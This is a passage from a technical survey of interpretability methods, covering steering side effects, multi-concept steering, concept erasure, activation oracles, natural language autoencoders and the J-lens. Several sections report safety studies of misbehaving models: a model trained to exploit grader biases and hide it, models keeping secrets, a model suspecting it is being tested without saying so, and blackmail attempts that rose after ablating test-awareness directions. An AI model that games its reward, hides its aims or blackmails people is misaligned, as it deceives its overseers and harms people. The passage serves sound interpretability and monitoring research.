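Four concepts in template sentences and two fairly small models are a narrow basis for a general claim. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered with mean-difference vectors instead of SAE features. Another language model then scored the generated text for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4, so the results don't depend on probes.

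Between 33 and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. Some of these side effects are expected, because a more thorough answer is usually less concise, but tense and voice have no such connection. A single pattern, roughly elaborate versus terse, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Among unsteered texts, the largest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10%, so the researchers' choice of behaviours doesn't fully explain the overlap.

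The effects often differed depending on which behaviour was steered. Where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. No similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained more than 23% of the variance. Checking that two vectors are nearly perpendicular therefore doesn't establish selectivity.

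*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) extends the evidence to 136 mathematical concepts and a model with 32 billion parameters. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, steering moved the intended concept in the right direction for 48 of the 53 vectors tested. The researchers also took texts about a specific concept, steered towards the broader concept it belongs to, and measured all 136 concepts in the resulting text. Ranked by how far each concept moved, the broader concept had a median rank between 17th and 48th, so typically at least 16 other concepts moved further than the intended one.

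## Steering or erasing several concepts together

Researchers sometimes want to change several concepts at once, such as making a text both more positive and more formal. They may also want to erase one concept without changing another, such as removing sentiment from an activation but leaving tense alone. How well either works depends on the angles between the concept vectors.

### Why adding concept vectors can fail

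The simplest way to steer K concepts is to add their vectors:

h_new = h + α_1 v_1 + … + α_K v_K.

Call the component of h along v_i the score for concept i. If every vector has length 1, this score changes by

α_i + Σ_{j≠i} α_j cos(v_i, v_j).

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between the vectors for five tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". Adding both vectors of the first pair at strength 1 therefore raises each tone's score by only 0.55, compared with 1.46 for the second pair.

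Differences in vector length make this interference worse. Among vectors for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14. Suppose two vectors have lengths 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45. Adding both changes the second concept's score by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so the activation moves away from the second concept even though the researcher added its vector.

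To change the scores by exactly s, a researcher can set the strengths to (VᵀV)⁻¹s, where the columns of V are the concept vectors. For "concise" and "expert", raising both scores by 1 takes a strength of 1.82 for each, and the total push has length 1.91 instead of the 1.41 that perpendicular vectors would need. The researcher still has to decide which scores to aim for, because equal scores don't produce equally noticeable changes in the text, and large pushes can make it incoherent.

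### One rotation in a shared subspace

Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, replaces the sum with a single rotation. The vector b_k is concept k's mean-difference vector, scaled to length 1.

1. For each concept, take b_k and one more direction, along which the differences between positive and negative examples vary most apart from b_k.
2. Combine the directions for all K concepts into one subspace, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of E. Two concepts usually give four dimensions.
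3. At each token, compute a weight g_k = max(0, −b_k·h), which is positive only if the activation points away from concept k.
4. Add up the vectors g_k b_k and scale the result to length 1. This is the target direction t. If every weight is zero, leave the token alone.
5. Point the part of h inside the subspace along t, without changing its length:

h_new = h − EEᵀh + ‖EEᵀh‖ t.

The rotation doesn't change the length of h, so a researcher can apply it at every layer without the build-up that repeated additions cause. However, one rotation may not raise every score. If an activation is already concise but not expert, t points along "expert", and the new score for "concise" is −0.45 times the length of the rotated part. The text would become less concise at that step, and a later rotation would have to restore the concision.

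After the rotation, ORBIT can also apply an optional boost, which adds g_k δ_k for each concept, times an overall strength. Here δ_k is the concept's mean-difference vector, projected onto the two directions from step 1. Because b_k is one of those directions, the projection changes nothing, so the boost adds the original concept vectors with weights that depend on the token, and it doesn't preserve length.

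The tests covered the five tones and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), in every combination of one, two or three. GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for the target attributes. The two baselines were ordinary vector addition and K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a classifier trained on all the attributes. The scores in the table are averages over three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

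| Targets | Unsteered | Addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 | 6.43 |
| Two tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| Three tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 |
| One trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 3.46 |
| Two traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 |

ORBIT's lead is large for traits but very small for three tones, where addition scored slightly higher in two of the three models. Scores are comparable only within a row, probably because the judge scores a tone differently when it has to score several at once. Each tone appears equally often in the pairs and the triples, so the unsteered average should be the same for both, but it is 3.92 for pairs and 5.20 for triples.

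Most of the gain seems to come from the boost. On pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with the rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost added, so the rotation accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Addition scored no higher than 2.16 at any strength in the same test. This suggests that intervening at every layer, and only on tokens that need it, matters a good deal.

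Ghasemi and colleagues also tried rotating towards each concept separately and then combining the results. For empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the separate rotations raised empathy from 6.75 to at most 7.56 and left sycophancy at about 2, while ORBIT reached 8.75 and 3.44. This difference would be good evidence for the shared subspace if ORBIT ran without the boost here. For "concise" and "expert", which conflict more, the best separate method averaged 6.91 and ORBIT averaged 7.03.

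ORBIT can evidently steer towards several attributes at once, but the judge scored only those attributes and the coherence of the text. Accuracy on six standard benchmarks mostly stayed within three points. None of these tests shows whether steering towards two traits also changes a third, so ORBIT's selectivity is unknown.

### Attributes that form at different times

Concepts can also interfere because they form at different times. Diffusion language models start from masked or corrupted text and refine every position over many steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained SAEs on four such models and tracked features for topic, sentiment and style. In one, MDLM, topic features reached half their final growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features only after 23%. In another, DREAM, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps.

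They report that steering with constant strength lowers text quality and shifts untargeted attributes, and that steering several attributes together does more damage. Topic features also separated their two classes two to three times as strongly as sentiment features did. Steering both at equal strength therefore shifts topic too far before it shifts sentiment far enough.

Zhou and colleagues correct for both problems. They divide the steps into blocks and push an attribute in proportion to how much its features normally grow in each block. They also measure how strong a push each attribute needs when steered alone, and push the easier ones less. To see why timing helps, suppose an attribute responds equally in one eighth of the steps and not at all in the rest, and the disruption from a push grows with the square of its strength. Concentrating the push in those steps then produces √8, or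 about 2.8, times the effect of a constant push for the same total disruption. Across seven tasks, the schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering.

The combined edit is still a sum. Zhou and colleagues justify this by noting that the attributes use almost entirely different SAE features. But different features can affect the same concepts, so the schedule probably reduces interference without removing it.

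### Erasing one concept and keeping another

Erasing a concept usually means removing the activation's component along the concept vector. If c₁ has length 1, the plain projection is

h − (c₁·h) c₁.

This also changes the score of any concept whose vector overlaps with c₁. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, derive an edit that avoids this. Put all the concept vectors in the columns of C, so that Cᵀh lists their scores. Let P_S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each concept to erase and a 0 for each concept to keep. The new activation r should be as close to h as possible and satisfy

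Cᵀr = (I − P_S) Cᵀh.

Minimising ½‖r − h‖² under this constraint gives r = h − Cλ for some list of numbers λ. Multiplying by Cᵀ and writing G = CᵀC gives

Gλ = P_S Cᵀh,

and therefore

r = h − C G⁺ P_S Cᵀh.

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which is the ordinary inverse as long as no concept vector is a combination of the others.

If c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and h = (2, 1), then h has a score of 2 for c₁ and 1.866 for c₂. To erase c₁, P_S keeps only the first score, giving (2, 0). Multiplying this by G⁻¹ gives (2.667, −1.333), so the formula subtracts 2.667c₁ − 1.333c₂ = (2, −1.155) from h.

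| Edit | Result | Score for c₁ | Score for c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.866 |
| Plain projection, c₁ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.866 |
| Joint formula, c₁ | (0, 2.155) | 0 | 1.866 |
| Plain projection, c₁ and then c₂ | (−0.433, 0.25) | −0.433 | 0 |
| Joint formula, both | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that erasing concepts one after another can fail, because removing c₂ brings back a component along c₁ with the opposite sign. The joint formula erases both concepts.

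For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, keeping the second score makes the edit 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as long as the plain projection. This factor is 1.15 in the example and 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. If the two vectors are identical, no edit can erase one score and keep the other, and the edit formula leaves both at half their original value.

### A preserved score is not preserved behaviour

The formula protects only the scores of listed concepts. If an unlisted third concept lies along (0, 1), plain projection leaves its score at 1, but the joint formula raises it to 2.155. The network's behaviour can also change even when the score for c₂ doesn't, because later layers may read c₂ along a direction other than c₂, as with the sentiment direction that read one concept and changed two.

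Erasure may also be incomplete. Canizales and colleagues used the image-and-text model CLIP to derive concept vectors from text descriptions, and checked some of the erasures with a separately trained probe. When they erased "horns" from the image model ResNet18, the probe's reading fell only from 0.65 to 0.42.

Researchers can test explanations that involve several concepts by erasing those concepts together. Canizales and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a classifier's answer, and the smallest sets that preserve the answer when every other concept on the list is erased. In one image of a ship, for example, the classifier changed its answer when they erased "bay" and "countryside" together. In one search, they found an average of about 1,600 minimal sets per image whose removal changed a correct answer of "car", although ten or fewer sets usually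 covered all the images in a group.

The effects of the concepts also interact. The search for sufficient sets relies on the answer staying the same when more concepts are restored to a set that is already sufficient. In tests on eight groups of images, it stayed the same in 53 to 99% of cases. Where it often changes, a researcher can't predict the effect of erasing a set of concepts from the effects of erasing each one alone.

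### LEACE and several labels

An earlier method starts from labels and doesn't need concept vectors. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can't beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. Among all the linear edits, with or without a constant shift, that achieve this, the following changes the activations least:

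r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing with a steering vector is a special case for activations that already have mean zero and no correlations.

LEACE can remove the covariance between activations and several labels at once, such as sentiment and tense. The result about predictors assumes a single label with any number of classes, so it applies to sentiment and tense separately but not to their combinations. For example, positive past-tense and negative present-tense sentences might share one average activation while the other two combinations share another. Sentiment and tense can then each have zero covariance with the activations, but a linear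 probe can still predict which pair of combinations a sentence belongs to. Treating each combination as its own class would fix this, but k yes-or-no concepts have 2^k combinations.

Erasing a long list of concepts can also remove too much. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the listed concepts covary with every direction in the space, so LEACE sets every activation to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

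Correlated concepts expose another limit. Take the earlier concepts a and b, which equal +1 or −1 and have a correlation of 0.6, but suppose that the network now stores both, as h = (a, b). The joint formula erases a by returning (0, b), and anyone who can read b can still guess a correctly 80% of the time. LEACE returns

(0, b − 0.6a),

which is uncorrelated with a. But it takes only four values, 0.4, −0.4, 1.6 and −1.6, and each corresponds to one combination of a and b. A nonlinear probe could therefore recover a perfectly. Even the sign of the result still equals b, so it predicts a with 80% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Noise would blur the four values in practice, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same two warnings about real embeddings: nonlinear predictors may recover the concept, and a linear score may still rank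 examples by it. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance with one chosen task label.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive if not even a nonlinear probe can recover the concept. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the edited activation, which depends on A only through X. Perfect erasure means that Z contains no information about A, or I(Z; A) = 0. Then

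I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

If an edit to an activation X removes all information about a concept A, the edited activation can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty left in X once A is known. An edit that keeps u bits, where u is greater than H(X | A), must reveal at least u − H(X | A) bits about the concept. The proof assumes that activations take finitely many values and that each value belongs to only one class of the concept.

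In the example with a and b, the activation contains 1.72 bits, and an edit that perfectly erases a can keep at most 0.72 of them. Keeping only the product ab reaches this limit. The product depends only on whether the two concepts agree, and they agree equally often for both values of a, so it contains no information about a. But it contains no information about b either, so an edit can keep as much information as possible and still lose the concept a researcher cares about.

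A simple calculation gives the limit for b itself. After perfect erasure, any guess at b has to be independent of a. Suppose the guess is +1 with probability p. Since b is +1 in 80% of cases when a is +1 and in 20% when a is −1, the guess can be right at most

½(1 − |0.8 − p|) + ½(1 − |0.2 − p|) ≤ 0.7

of the time. For balanced concepts with a positive correlation ρ, the limit is 1 − ρ/2. No method can do better, however the network stores the two concepts, because the limit comes from the data. If the model's behaviour changes after someone perfectly erases a, the damage to b might be the cause. A dataset in which the concepts are uncorrelated avoids this problem.

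### Erasing "Male" and keeping lipstick

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested nonlinear erasure on strongly correlated concepts. They used CLIP's activations for celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. When they erased "Male", for example, they checked whether probes could still detect the five attributes most correlated with it: wearing lipstick, heavy makeup, no beard, attractive and five-o'clock shadow. The correlation between "Male" and wearing lipstick had a magnitude of about 0.8.

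MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the target concept and finds the direction that changes the probe's output most. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited activations vary, which is meant to protect other concepts without requiring a list of them. It then takes a small step along that part to reduce the target concept. It repeats this process for 60 rounds but retrains the probe only every eight. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences in variance between the classes.

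The next table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method brought within half a point of chance, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Each column applies a different limit on how far average accuracy could fall for the five most correlated attributes. INLP is an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its direction.

| Method | At most 1 point | At most 3 points | At most 10 points |
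|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| INLP | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| MANCE++ | 15 | 28 | 36 |

MANCE++ did best when some damage was allowed, but INLP erased more attributes under the strictest limit on damage. With the five least correlated attributes as controls, MANCE++ reduced 35 attributes to chance with a loss of at most 1 point, so correlation makes the task hard.

These results may overstate how well erasure works in general. For rare attributes such as baldness, guessing "no" every time is very accurate, so accuracy doesn't have to fall far to reach chance. Avitan and colleagues also picked the best round of each iterative method using the same 300 test images on which they reported its accuracy, and one percentage point is only three images.

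A large loss in one attribute can have little effect on the average over five. If "Male" and lipstick were balanced labels with a correlation of magnitude 0.8, perfect erasure of "Male" would leave lipstick readable with at most 60% accuracy. A fall from 95% to 60% would lower the average by only 7 points, which the loosest limit allows. If lipstick stayed fully readable, its label alone would predict "Male" with 90% accuracy, so a probe that predicted "Male" only at chance would have missed the remaining information.

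## Describing activations without choosing a concept first

Probes, interchange interventions and tests for side effects all start from a list of concepts. If a network represents something that nobody listed, researchers will probably miss it. In an analysis like ICON, it becomes part of the unexplained share.

An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance, and its active features describe several concepts together. But researchers assume isolation again when they name the features one by one, because each name is accurate only if the feature has one meaning. They may also need to combine several features to recover one concept. And because training fixes the set of features, an SAE may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training text.

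Newer methods describe activations in words, which can be combined to express a concept that has no feature of its own. But a fluent description can be wrong or incomplete.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target.

1. Run the target model on a text and save its activations v_1, …, v_K at one layer, for one token or several.
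2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation h_i at the corresponding placeholder:

h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ v_i/‖v_i‖.

4. Let the oracle's later layers compute as usual and write an answer.

The formula rescales v_i to the length of h_i, so the oracle receives only the direction of v_i. The oracle can compare the strengths of sentiment and tense within an activation, but doubling the activation's length doesn't change the oracle's input.

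The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the target model had received, such as to adopt a formal tone. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations, a task that needs no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

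Training therefore still uses labels for particular concepts, but one oracle learns from all of them and can also answer questions unlike those it was trained on. A researcher who asks only about sentiment won't learn about tense, but an open-ended question might reveal both.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the network's internals. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed encoded instructions without revealing them. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best method that uses only the model's text. That method has the model complete a sentence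 such as "The secret is".

These oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before those models were taught the secrets. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the information came from the activations. But each test has a single correct answer, so the results don't show how many of an activation's concepts an oracle would describe.

### Confidence in an oracle's answers

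An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to assign confidence scores to the answers. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The comparison used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word task, where their accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%.

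Asking the oracle to state its confidence gave no useful signal for any of the four. In one example, an oracle reported 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. A better measure of confidence was the share of the most common answer when the same question was asked twenty times with some randomness. In the same example, this share was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

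The most accurate method was a forced choice, in which the researchers computed the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. This made every oracle more accurate, and in the best case more than doubled its accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues think this is because oracles often produce generic words such as "secret" when they write freely.

However, a forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an open question was supposed to avoid. It also assumes that only one answer is correct. If an activation represents both positive sentiment and past tense, the confidences for those two answers can't both be above 50%, because they sum to at most 1. A researcher interested in several concepts would need to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each, which is close to using a set of probes.

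An oracle can also fail because of which layer the activation came from. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% for activations from three quarters of the way through the network but 6% for those from halfway. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know or can take from the text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

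FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over examples. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

1. Take snippets of text and have another language model write a short summary of what matters for predicting the next words.
2. Train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
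3. Sample several descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer and score them by how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring descriptions more likely.
4. Meanwhile, keep training the reconstructor on the new descriptions.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. A high FVE doesn't require readable text, and some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text, but the descriptions stayed readable when the summaries were used. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, so they don't seem to be a private code between the two models.

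The score favours concepts that account for more of the variance. Suppose sentiment accounts for 90% of an activation's variance and tense for the other 10%, along perpendicular directions. A description that never mentions tense can then reach an FVE of 0.9, higher than any of these NLAs, even if the later layers rely on tense as much as on sentiment. An NLA describes several concepts at once, but training rewards it little for including one that accounts for a small share of the variance.

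### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether models use what the descriptions mention. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description already included "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model no longer used "rabbit" as its rhyme, but only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the new lines were odd.

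This edit changed several related concepts in one step, without a dataset for any of them. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the incentive. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

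A sentence can also connect concepts that an SAE would list separately. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the model that graded its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent tools for finding the cause of this behaviour. The agent could find it with an NLA, without seeing the training data. When it used an SAE trained on the same generic text as the NLA, it found features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

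This result is weaker evidence about the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model being studied, so it had already learned about the biases and may have added some of this knowledge to its descriptions. The secret-word tests of activation oracles don't have this problem.

### False details in fluent descriptions

NLA descriptions also contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

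The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the FVE rose. A description can therefore become more useful for reconstruction without becoming more accurate, probably because a false detail can still indicate the right topic. In tests that deleted one claim at a time, deleting false but relevant claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims did the most harm, but the differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

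Repetition is a more practical check. A claim that appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on recurring themes and distrust isolated details. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about what the model suspects or intends is correct.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

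### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive it from the effect that activations have on the model's own output. For each layer ℓ, they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Each derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second, and the average covers a thousand texts. The model already has a matrix W_U that converts its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The rows of W_U J_ℓ therefore give one direction per token, which represents the activation's average tendency to make the model produce that token, now or later. To read an activation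 h, a researcher computes

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the list in a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. There was no sign of the citrus fruits or the arithmetic in the text it wrote.

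The average can hide effects that depend on context. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it. This may happen in practice, since Shafran and Geva found vectors that promoted a concept in one text and suppressed it in another. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the average also suffers from very noisy derivatives at some token positions. Their improved version, the J++ lens, computes a separate matrix for each cluster of similar activations and then combines the matrices, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But the result is still one matrix per layer, so opposite effects in different contexts could cancel.

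### What the workspace contains

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens directions overlap. "Orange" might score highly partly because "lemon" does. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues also use a form of joint estimation. They look for a small set of tokens whose directions v_w, with positive weights c_w, add up to the best approximation of the activation:

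h ≈ Σ c_w v_w.

In the middle layers, about 25 directions typically contributed more than random directions would. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than random directions did. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small part of the activation to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many processes in the brain can use.

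To test its role, they split concept vectors into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace that item with another. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This difference is partly expected, because J-lens directions are defined by their effect on the model's words.

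Heavy removal of the strongest J-lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification. The J-lens therefore finds information the model needs for some kinds of reasoning, but not everything the model uses.

Tense is the clearest example of how the J-lens list can miss something the model represents. When the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, its predictions had the correct tense, but "past" never appeared near the top of the list. It did appear there when the researchers instead asked when the events took place. A researcher with only the first list might conclude that the model didn't represent tense.

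The number of words on the J-lens list is also a poor guide to the number of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared in the J-lens at any one point, even counting all the middle layers. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. Dozens of animal names may therefore represent a single concept, "animal". The J-lens list also doesn't show which concepts belong to which entity.

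### Concepts longer than one token

Many concepts don't correspond to a single token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the intermediate concept is a black hole, but the J-lens can show only "black". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same average.

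Gong and colleagues developed a method called Concept Lens for such cases.

1. Take a token from the J-lens list, such as "black", and have the model complete it into a concept, given the original text.
2. Put each candidate in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. Average the activations over parts of that sentence and subtract the background that is common to all candidates.
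3. Convert the resulting vector to the layer of interest and rank the candidate alongside ordinary tokens by how closely it matches the original activation.

The test used 2,400 prompts with a known intermediate concept, in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The J-lens ranked the correct concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts. The R-lens, a variant that computes the derivatives differently, did so for 54.5%. An earlier method, which requires a fixed list of concepts, reached 21.7%.

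Most failures came from the first step. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Like activation oracles, the method works much better when someone already knows which concept to look for.

The score also doesn't account for false positives. A top ten with one correct concept and nine irrelevant ones counts as a success, so a researcher can't use the 54.5% figure to judge how many of the concepts in a list are correct. Gong and colleagues do provide some causal evidence. When they replaced one concept's vector with another's, the models' answers moved towards those associated with the new concept.

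### Checking descriptions against behaviour

These methods are most useful for things a model doesn't write down, which are also the hardest to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned a suspicion in its text.

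Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion of being tested. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test changed the descriptions in the expected direction. More realistic prompts never increased the rate of flagged responses and often lowered it, although several differences were within the noise. But the NLA also missed suspicions that the model stated openly. In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, even the descriptions of tokens next to a statement of suspicion didn't mention a test.

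In a similar scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake" and "scenario", from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is good evidence that the directions affected the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that reduced suspicion alone caused the change, because removing 28 directions could easily have changed other concepts too.

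Researchers therefore tend to use these tools to suggest explanations, which they then test in other ways. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts the main claims about the J-lens but expects it to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

Demand for methods that look inside models is nevertheless growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring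 methods that inspect activations directly.

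## When a list of concepts leaves out how they are combined

Even a complete and accurate list of the concepts in an activation can fail to show what the model represents, because the same concepts can form different statements. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to recover whole statements instead, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

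### Chalmers's argument

The argument has roughly this form:

1. To explain and predict what an AI system does, people need to know its goals and its model of the world.
2. Goals and models of the world are attitudes to propositions.
3. The active concepts don't determine the proposition. A command to kill humans and a command not to kill them both involve the concepts "kill" and "humans".
4. The proposition doesn't determine the attitude. A system that represents a war might believe that one has started, or might have the goal of starting one.
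5. So a list of active concepts isn't enough to explain what the system does.

Step 3 still holds if "not" counts as a concept. A longer list would then distinguish the two commands, but it wouldn't show what "not" applies to. "Kill the humans and don't damage the machines" contains the same concepts as "damage the machines and don't kill the humans". Step 4 also holds if the list includes attitudes. Chalmers allows that an SAE feature might encode an attitude, such as having a goal, but "goal" on a list wouldn't show which proposition is the goal.

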